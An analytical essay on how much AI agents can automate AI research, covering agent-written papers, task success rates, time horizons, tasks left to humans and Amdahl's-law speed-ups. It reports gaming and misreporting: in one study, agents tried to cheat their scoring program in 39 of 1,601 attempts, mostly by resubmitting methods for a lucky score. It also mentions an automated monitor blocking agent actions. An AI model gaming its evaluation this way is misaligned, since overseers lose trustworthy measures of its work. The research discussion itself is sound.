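They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to fix only one software bug. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

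The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do with their results. On the persona question, the agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on weak evidence, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

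The agents also had an AI reviewer to check their work. It read their drafts over fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents needed a new approach and had time to try one, but they kept repairing the same paper by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Anthropic's staff had noticed that Opus 4.6 had a similar difficulty revising its plans. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge, since it might have rejected any paper.

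To test whether the software around the model had caused the problems, the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent found a more realistic dataset but had most of the same problems. It also used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little for properly testing its best candidate.

The study covers only two questions. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team, which includes Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team discloses this and has released much of the underlying material so that others can judge the study.

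The bigger problem for an entry-level threshold is that a junior researcher working alone might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, and the study didn't include one for comparison. She would normally have a manager, who could have told her on the first evening to test the other two methods. The study is good evidence that these models couldn't do open-ended research alone in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that they couldn't do a junior's job with ordinary supervision.

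### What OpenAI's research intern can do

OpenAI's "research intern" gets more help, since people define its tasks and direct its work. Even so, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This figure comes from six months of use. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be a brief correction or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much work people still did.

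In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

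Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If success at launching a run and success at monitoring it were independent, an agent would do both successfully only about 28% of the time.

Infobae also reports that in an internal poll of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. The researcher in this comparison still chooses the work and catches mistakes, so the poll shows how useful the model is as an assistant, but not what would happen if AI replaced both the engineer and the researcher.

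### Choosing the next step

Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. The sessions came from general users, not AI researchers, and the figures don't show whether Claude could have made the decisions that people made, or the reverse.

The same study gives some evidence that the human contribution matters. Anthropic rated how well each user understood the task, then measured how often sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions did so 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, so success may depend more on the user understanding the problem than on exceptional ability.

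Anthropic's comparison of next steps tests the planning side more directly. At the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, suggested a better step 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure was 64% for Claude Mythos Preview.

That is fast progress for five months, though with only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. It also doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when her decision was weak. When her decision was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were like one of these two groups, the model would beat her more often than not only if more than two-thirds of her decisions were weak, and a working researcher probably goes wrong less often than that.

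The test also gave the model some help. Anthropic had already found the moment when a decision mattered, whereas a researcher has to realise for herself when to stop and think. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the copy of Claude judging them could have picked one that sounded good but would have failed in practice.

### When automated researchers succeed

The strongest evidence that AI can work without human direction comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattering users. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program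 before trying again.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one on each of the ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models. The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

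In another comparison, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in 30 others the AI chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If human taste were essential at this stage, the first group should have done better.

The conditions strongly favoured the agents. People had chosen the faults and the tests that defined success. Attempts were inexpensive, so the agents could make about 150 and keep the best, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of producing an excellent method, 150 independent attempts would produce at least one about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result, and they don't treat the comparison with people as direct.

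Much of the agents' success also seems to have come from refining familiar ideas. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique, and runs that explored a wider range of ideas didn't do better. The score also needed protection from cheating, which the team found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

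These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The most important difference was probably the feedback. An agent that gets a trustworthy score every half hour can succeed despite mediocre judgement, because it quickly finds out which ideas work. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions had no such score, so their early mistakes affected all their later work.

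The method may extend to more realistic work. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But people again decided what the audit should measure.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

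METR's time horizon is a common summary of how much a model can do alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a given probability. The best-known figures use 50%. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. Anthropic now gives the 50% figure as 12 hours.

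We would expect some of this difference because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If every minute of work carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). GPT-5's 80% horizon would then be about 44 minutes, and Opus 4.6's would be more than four and a half hours on the first estimate. The actual figures are much lower, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model with uneven skills can fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones.

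A 50% success rate can mean two things. The model might have an even chance of completing each task, in which case a second attempt would help a lot. Or it might always complete the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest, in which case retrying would achieve nothing. The difference would matter a lot to an employer, particularly if the failures were all in one part of the job.

The estimates for the best models are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in task length don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Rapid growth on short tasks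 is therefore weaker evidence about week-long projects than it seems.

In November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Some AI researchers design useful tests as part of their ordinary work, so this failure is more relevant than a low score on a puzzle.

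### Whether the gaps will close together

One view is that these gaps are temporary and will all close as models become more capable overall. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining a joke or solving a linguistic riddle, which AI systems once failed at but later learned to do. It also argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model doesn't need exceptional taste to do most of the work that advances the field.

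Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

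The opposing view is that the last gaps will persist because models improve fastest where success is easy to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own agents, which could test far fewer ideas if a fault showed up only after days of work and took many long runs to measure.

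Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks hide this problem because they favour clear-cut tasks. Naam finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This evidence is useful because the tasks came from actual work. But researchers may give better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would make the growth look slower than it is.

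OpenAI's figures are mixed on whether success rates on longer tasks are catching up with those on shorter ones. The gap was 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October, but the rate on longer tasks grew faster in relative terms, nearly tripling while the rate on shorter tasks doubled. Agents working alone still fail at most of the longer tasks.

The evidence suggests that the gaps in ability will shrink at different speeds. A permanent barrier looks unlikely because models have improved at choosing next steps. But Opus 4.8's results were very different with and without a reliable score, which suggests that the hardest decisions will take longer to automate. Some tasks may also stay with people for reasons other than ability.

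Repeating the NeurIPS study with newer models would be a good test of this. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and to include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the reviewers' grades rise quickly, the agents' judgement may be catching up with their engineering. If the engineering improves but the agents still commit to a weak idea on the first day, the gap will look harder to close. A poor result from Fable 5 would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic has deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

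## The tasks left to humans

In the hypothetical 40-hour week, AI can do 33 hours of the junior researcher's work. The other seven hours go to residual tasks, which still need a human after AI has taken over the rest. A person spends two hours proposing experiments, two deciding what to try next, two in meetings and reviewing colleagues' code, and one getting approval and answering for results. Whether a model meets the whole-role definition depends entirely on these tasks and on why a person still does each one.

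### Why a person still does a task

There are at least six possible reasons, and only some of them say anything about what the model can do.

| Why a person does the task | Example | Should it keep a whole-role threshold unmet? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it well enough | Proposing experiments | Yes |
| Nobody can yet check whether the model does it well | Abandoning a line of research that might have paid off next year | Only if other evidence suggests that the model fails |
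| Law or company policy requires a person | Approving a change to shared code | No |
| Someone has to answer for the result | Taking the blame for a wrong number | No, though finding and correcting the number is work |
| The work needs a body or physical access | Replacing a faulty cable | Yes, unless the threshold excludes physical work |
| Colleagues prefer a person | Talking through a half-formed idea | Only if the person gives better help |

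Tasks that nobody can check are the hardest to classify. A lab has good reason to keep a person in charge of them, but its uncertainty doesn't show that the model would do them badly. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company, so under that policy an unchecked task should count as one the model can do. This presumption should apply only to models whose failures people have looked for and not found. Otherwise, a poor model would get credit for everything that is hard to measure. Looking for failures is useful even when the final result can't be checked, because poor judgement often shows much earlier. In the study of unpublished conference papers, for example, the agents that settled on a weak idea within hours had visibly failed at choosing a direction.

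A colleague's preference for asking a person can also hide a real difference in ability, since the person may remember why the team dropped an idea last spring. But if she rates the model's written advice as highly as a person's when she doesn't know who wrote either, her preference is no reason to say that the model can't do the job.

### "Cannot" and "may not"

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reserves some tasks for humans regardless of whether AI is able to do them. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify it. It also requires the person who submits the change to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The policy followed a 2025 meeting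 where the kernel's maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable, as reported in It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

A model that wrote better kernel code than anyone alive would still not be allowed to sign its work. If signing counts as one of the tasks in a kernel developer's role, no model can automate the role while that rule stands, even though signing only means adding a line that takes a few seconds.

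A whole-role threshold is not met if the model fails even one essential task. If a forbidden task counts as a failed one, an AI company could stay below the threshold just by requiring a human signature on every experiment, without ever testing the model. An 80% task-share definition weighted by hours is much less exposed to this problem, because signing takes up almost none of the week.

Counting forbidden tasks as not automated would also let one precaution delay others. Suppose a company worried about its agents stops them from starting training runs without approval. This is sensible, but it would move the model further from the threshold and could delay the safeguards triggered there. If the company later dropped the approval rule to save time, the same model could cross the threshold immediately. The safeguards would then be late by however long the model had already been able to do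 the job.

Read literally, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) doesn't confuse the tasks left to humans with the tasks models can't do, because its threshold concerns ability. The policy also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve deployments. That requirement would have existed however good the models became, so it can't have been evidence of what they couldn't do.

Epoch AI's automation levels distinguish less clearly between what a model can do and what it is allowed to do. A task could stay at AL4 because the model needs correcting or because the company insists on approving its work. An AL5 system also deploys its own solution, so if Anthropic always requires a person to approve deployment, it will never record AL5 for that work, however capable Claude is. Each task should have two grades, one for how independently the model could work and one for how independently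 it is allowed to.

The second grade could come from what Chan and colleagues call an AI permission list, which records the actions AI may take and the human approval each one needs. They warn that the list may not match practice, because a company may grant exceptions easily or people may approve actions without much thought.

A lab could find the first grade without suspending its rules. It could ask the model to record a decision on each proposed code change before the human reviewer decides, but let only the human's decision take effect. After a few months, it could compare the bugs each had missed. The test would show whether the human was making up for a weakness in the model's judgement, though not how the model would behave if its approval counted.

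Some rules do exist because of such a weakness. A company might ban agents from starting large runs after they have wasted a week of computing on bad ones. The wasted runs should count as evidence that the model can't do the task. The ban adds no further evidence, and it may stay in force long after a better model has stopped making the same mistakes.

### What "remote-only" and "entry-level" remove

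The two qualifiers in Anthropic's earlier threshold already excluded some residual tasks. "Remote-only" doesn't remove any of the seven hours in the invented week, since the researcher does all of them on a laptop. But it does weaken some preferences for a human over an AI, since a senior colleague who likes to discuss ideas over lunch couldn't do that with a remote employee either.

A few physical actions remain even in a remote job. The researcher may have to touch a security key to log in, or show her face on a video call to prove who she is. A model can't do these things, but the company requires them only to confirm that an authorised person is there, and it could give an agent its own credentials instead.

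"Entry-level" excludes more tasks than it first seems to, because a new employee isn't allowed to do everything either. Suppose a senior researcher must approve every large training run. The junior's task is then only to request approval, which a model can also do. The kernel's signature is different because a human beginner may sign and a model may not. If a rule that requires a person would also stop a new employee, the task belongs to someone else's role. If it would stop only the model, the rule is a restriction on AI and shouldn't count against the model's ability.

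The word might also exclude some of the judgement from the role, which is a much bigger concession. Anthropic describes its less experienced staff as carrying out tasks that someone else has specified. By that description, proposing experiments and deciding what to try next aren't entry-level work, so four of the seven remaining hours drop out of the role. The other three go to meetings, code review, approvals and answering for results, which people may be doing mostly because of rules and preferences. The model could then meet the threshold immediately.

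But that describes a researcher in her first months better than one at the end of her first year. When Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude could replace a junior researcher, they counted its weak judgement against it. The two qualifiers therefore leave open how much judgement the job requires, and models and junior researchers differ most in judgement.

### When senior staff take over the rest

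A lab can stop hiring juniors before any model can do their whole job if its senior staff take over the remaining tasks. Suppose a senior researcher supervises two juniors who each work the invented week. When they leave, she takes on their combined 14 hours of remaining tasks but saves the six hours a week she spent supervising them. Her workload grows by eight hours a week, and she makes room by giving AI some of her own coding.

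A year later the lab has no junior researcher role and produces as much as before. But the lab's work would get worse if it gave a model the whole job, including the choice of experiments.

A staff list alone would not show this. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the number and seniority of researchers, partly because a smaller staff has less time for oversight. They also note that the number can change with funding or the job market, and could even rise as AI improves, because people become more valuable while the work still depends on them. The number of juniors is worth publishing, but it needs to be accompanied by a record of who now does the juniors' remaining tasks.

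Companies could also use reassignment to move the threshold. If a company formally transferred all decisions about experiments to senior staff before an assessment, the junior job would contain only work that AI could do, and the threshold would be met early. A company that wanted to delay it could add a little difficult judgement to every junior's job description. Using a list of tasks fixed at an earlier date prevents both. On that list, proposing experiments still counts as two hours of a junior's work, whoever does it now.

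The hours counted for each task should stay fixed too. An experienced researcher may need only twenty minutes for a decision that took a junior an hour, or she may rush it because she has agents waiting. In both cases, people would spend less time on the task even though the model had not improved at it. The lab will also eventually need new senior researchers, and it has stopped training them.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

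Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which limits how much research can speed up. To apply a threshold for when the job counts as automated, we need to know whether this review was part of the old job or is new work created by automation. It can be either, depending on which code people are reviewing and how much review that code would have needed before.

Suppose a colleague's job used to include an hour a week reviewing the junior's code before she merged it. If AI now writes the same code and the review still takes an hour, the model needs no more help than the junior did. But if the review takes four hours, people are spending three extra hours because AI wrote the code. This extra review replaces some of the care the junior took while writing, though it may look like a new activity. Subtracting those three hours from the 33 that AI saved lowers the model's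 share of her work from 82.5% to 75%, below an 80% threshold.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' time, with reviewing AI output listed separately from primary research work. That makes sense for seeing how the working week is changing. But if a company used the same division to calculate a task share and left out the time spent reviewing AI output, it would report a share of 82.5% and miss the extra work.

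Much of the code review at Anthropic probably isn't part of the old job, because some of the extra code is for projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Reviewing that code may exhaust the reviewers, but it doesn't show that AI has failed to automate what a junior researcher used to do.

Under the whole-role definition, the three extra hours of review count against the model only if they make up for something it does badly. The model falls short if reviewers keep finding mistakes that a junior wouldn't have made. If they find no more mistakes than they used to, and read more carefully only because a policy requires it, the extra review is a restriction rather than evidence of a weakness. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. If those who thought so are right, more of the extra review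 is now precautionary.

Claude also does some of the reviewing, as an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so adding the automated reviewer is an improvement. But the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch and Claude misses, so it doesn't show that Claude could replace the human reviewers.

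Chan and colleagues propose a more useful record, which tracks defects in AI-generated work by how carefully people reviewed it. If closely read code had no fewer defects than code someone only glanced at, close reading might have become a formality. But a company would have to choose at random which changes to read closely, because reviewers spend longest on the code that worries them, and careful review could otherwise appear to make code worse.

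People already check only a tiny part of what agents do. According to Mint, an automated monitor examines every action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it happens. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. AI can check routine work at a scale that people can't. People still have to judge the few unusual cases that the company's monitoring passes on, and a reviewer can do that only if she still understands the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If someone in that position approves a change, her approval adds very little.

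### Publishing the list

A company that uses a role-based threshold should publish a list with each assessment of the tasks people still do, the reason a person does each one, and what would remove that reason. The list for the invented week might look like this.

| Residual task | Hours | Why a person does it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing experiments | 2 | The model's proposals are usually worse | Reviewers who don't know the source rate its proposals as highly as a junior's |
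| Deciding what to try next | 2 | Nobody can yet check its long-term choices | A year of recorded choices that turn out as well as hers |
| Meetings | 1 | Colleagues prefer a person | Colleagues find the model just as helpful |
| Reviewing colleagues' code | 1 | Company policy requires a human reviewer | A change of policy |
| Getting approval and answering for results | 1 | The company wants a named person to be responsible | No improvement in the model would |

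In this example, proposing experiments is the only task that keeps the model from meeting the threshold. If the next model could do it well, that model would meet the whole-role definition even though people still did the other five hours of work. The company would also have to support each reason it gives for leaving a task to humans. It should give examples of the model's failures if it claims the model can't do a task, and if it cites a policy, it should report how well the model makes the same decisions when it has no authority.

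The list would take little extra work to produce, since a company that uses agents already has to decide what they may do. Chan and colleagues point out that permission lists can reveal weaknesses in a company's security, but that broad statements, such as whether AI may change production code without approval, are less risky. The company could publish a broad version and show the details to outside evaluators. Even the broad version would be an improvement, because the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

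The most important change to look for is in the column of reasons. Suppose the company keeps a person in charge of proposing experiments one year because the model's ideas are worse, and the next year because its policy requires a person. The same researcher might spend two hours on the task in both years, but the model would have met the threshold in between.

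## How much partial automation speeds up research

The seven hours a week that people still work also limit how much the research can speed up. Even if AI did the other 33 hours of work in the hypothetical week instantly, the week's work would still take seven hours. A researcher working 40 hours a week could therefore do at most 40 ÷ 7, or about 5.7, times as much work as before.

### Amdahl's law

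This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time spent on tasks AI can take over, and let s be how many times faster AI does them. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p, and AI's part now takes p/s. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

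S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the invented week, p is 0.825, or 33 of 40 hours. If AI does those 33 hours of work ten times faster, they take 3.3 hours and the whole week's work takes 10.3, so S is about 3.9. If AI does them a hundred times faster, S rises only to about 5.5, because the seven hours of human work now take up nearly all the time.

| Share of hours automated | Hours left to people | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Ceiling if AI is instant |
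|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 82.5% | 7 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 2 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.2 | 100 |

The maximum speedup rises most when the last few per cent of the work is automated. If people still do eight hours of a 40-hour job, automating one more hour raises the maximum from 5 times to 5.7 times, but if they do only two, automating one more raises it from 20 times to 40 times.

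This means some forecasts require more automation than they seem to. In one future that Anthropic considers likely, people still set research directions and judge results, but a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain requires that people do at most 24 minutes of the work that used to fill a 40-hour week. The researcher in the example spends four hours a week just proposing experiments and deciding what to try next.

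The law assumes that the amount of leftover work stays the same. If people spend three extra hours checking AI's code, they work ten hours instead of seven, and the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 4. Choosing what to do can also take longer, because AI produces more to choose from. Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But AI can help with tasks it can't take over. If it made the seven leftover hours 1.5 times faster, and the other 33 ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be 5 instead of 3.9.

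### When tasks can replace one another

Amdahl's law also assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, but in research it sometimes can. Someone whose agents can run twenty experiments can choose them less carefully than someone with time for only one, because each bad choice matters less.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when one task can't replace another at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Under a standard model in which the researcher moves her freed time to wherever it helps most, the speed-up becomes:

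S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s^(1 − σ))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As long as σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the ones that aren't automated still limit the speedup, though the limit may be very high. For the invented week, the formula gives these results.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Ceiling if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
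| 0.25 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 33 |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference when AI is ten times faster, but an enormous one when AI's part of the work takes almost no time. At an elasticity of 0.5, Anthropic's hundredfold company would need to automate only 90% of the hours, leaving the researcher her four hours for choosing experiments. So people may agree about what the models can do today and still disagree about how far automation could speed up research.

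Nobody knows the right value for AI research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about the whole economy, cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Across that range, the ceiling for the invented week runs from about 24 to more than 600,000, so the estimates hardly narrow the answer. They also concern how easily machines replace workers across an economy, which is quite different from how easily extra experiments replace good judgement.

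The formula optimistically assumes that the researcher spends her freed time on the leftover tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the same assumption by default but acknowledges that this may give a relatively aggressive estimate. It also considers the opposite extreme, in which nobody moves to the leftover tasks. With an elasticity of 0.25, that would reduce the ceiling for the invented week from 10 to about 1.8, because the lab's researchers would still spend only four hours a week choosing experiments, even with plenty of code.

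Similar limits appear in work on economic growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2017 that AI able to generate ideas could in principle cause explosive growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit it. Charles Jones has since called such bottlenecks "weak links". In a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth still slows if the elasticity is below 1, because human labour improves slowly.

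Automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up research only once. Research might run 3.9 times as fast as before, but it would stay at that pace until AI took over more tasks or got faster at the ones it already did.

### How one task changes the value of the others

The models above track how much of each task gets done, while the O-ring model tracks how well people do it. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the model to the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, and its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the finished product is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin the rest, and improving one makes every other task more valuable.

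Suppose an experiment's value is the quality of its code times the quality of its idea. If the code is at 0.8, a researcher who improves the idea from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.08 to the value. If AI has already raised the code to 1, the same improvement adds 0.10. Better AI has therefore made the researcher's judgement worth 25% more.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, she can spend more of her fixed time on the others and do them better. A lab might therefore gain from automation without running more experiments, because its researchers would choose better ones.

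This can make automation happen in jumps. Suppose AI can do two of a researcher's tasks, each at 90% of her quality. If she hands over one, she has time to improve the rest of her work by 8%. Overall quality is then 0.9 × 1.08, or 97% of what it was, so she would do better to keep the task. If she hands over both, she can improve the rest by 25%, and overall quality is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.25, or 101%. Gans and Goldfarb find that it can make sense to automate tasks only in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. The share of research that AI does could therefore jump after a small improvement in the models.

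They also conclude that when tasks are complements, adding up each task's exposure to automation will overstate how many workers AI displaces. A task share is such a sum, so it can measure how much of the researcher's week AI has taken over, but not how much the lab still depends on her.

### The limit from computing power

Automating a researcher's work doesn't shorten the time her project spends waiting for computations to finish. Suppose a project needs one week of her time and then one week of computing. If AI makes her part 3.9 times faster, the project takes about 1.26 weeks instead of two, so it is only 1.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did her entire job instantly, the project would still take a week, which is only twice as fast. She could start other projects while she waits, but if the lab's chips are already busy, those projects will have to wait too.

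People disagree about how much computing power limits AI research. The limit may be serious because small experiments can mislead. For example, the method that Claude agents found for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to production scale. If ideas have to be tested in large runs, faster coding won't help much.

But AI can also make better use of the chips by writing more efficient code and ending failing runs earlier. Claude made code that trains a small model run roughly 52 times as fast. This suggests how large such gains could be on a narrow task, though Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

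The company's view is consistent with both possibilities. The company says large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. It lists chips and electricity among the things that could stall progress. If AI systems could build their own successors, it expects the pace to depend entirely on computing power or on how quickly the systems find ways to use that power more efficiently.

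METR's study of Anthropic is the best recent evidence, and it suggests that the limit is still some way off. According to thezvi, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would significantly slow progress over the next twelve months. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. The finding also covers only one well-funded company for one year, and a lab with fewer chips might reach the limit much sooner.

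### From more code to more software

In software, researchers can measure how much of a speed-up reaches the end of a process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that work on their own. This is how much output rose after developers had adopted all of these tools.

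| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for it.

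Amdahl's law gives a similar result for the invented week, in which writing code takes ten of the 40 hours. Making only that task 17.3 times faster would make the whole week's work 1.3 times faster. The close match is partly luck, since the hours are invented and writing 17 times as many lines isn't the same as working 17 times as fast. Still, the calculation shows that a huge increase in code can come with only a small increase in finished software.

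Demirer and colleagues found an even wider gap when they looked at whether anyone used the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch hadn't. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

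Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the most ambitious may have adopted them when they were about to do more work anyway. The study tried to account for this by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. It also couldn't measure quality directly, or cover most of the software that companies use internally, which is mostly what an AI lab writes. The bottleneck can also change. Autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%, so later tools have helped with more than typing.

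### The speed-up inside Anthropic

For a frontier AI company, the equivalent of a release is a better model. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures didn't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". It also judged the model far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers. It had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

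Anthropic described outside testing as consistent with the September finding. METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called this evaluation preliminary and didn't intend it to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

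Although no sustained doubling was found, the estimates do show some acceleration. The Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's November estimate from benchmark scores was higher, at 1.9, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a smaller speed-up this year, between 1.15 and 1.3.

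METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. The 1.9 figure could also be too high, because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

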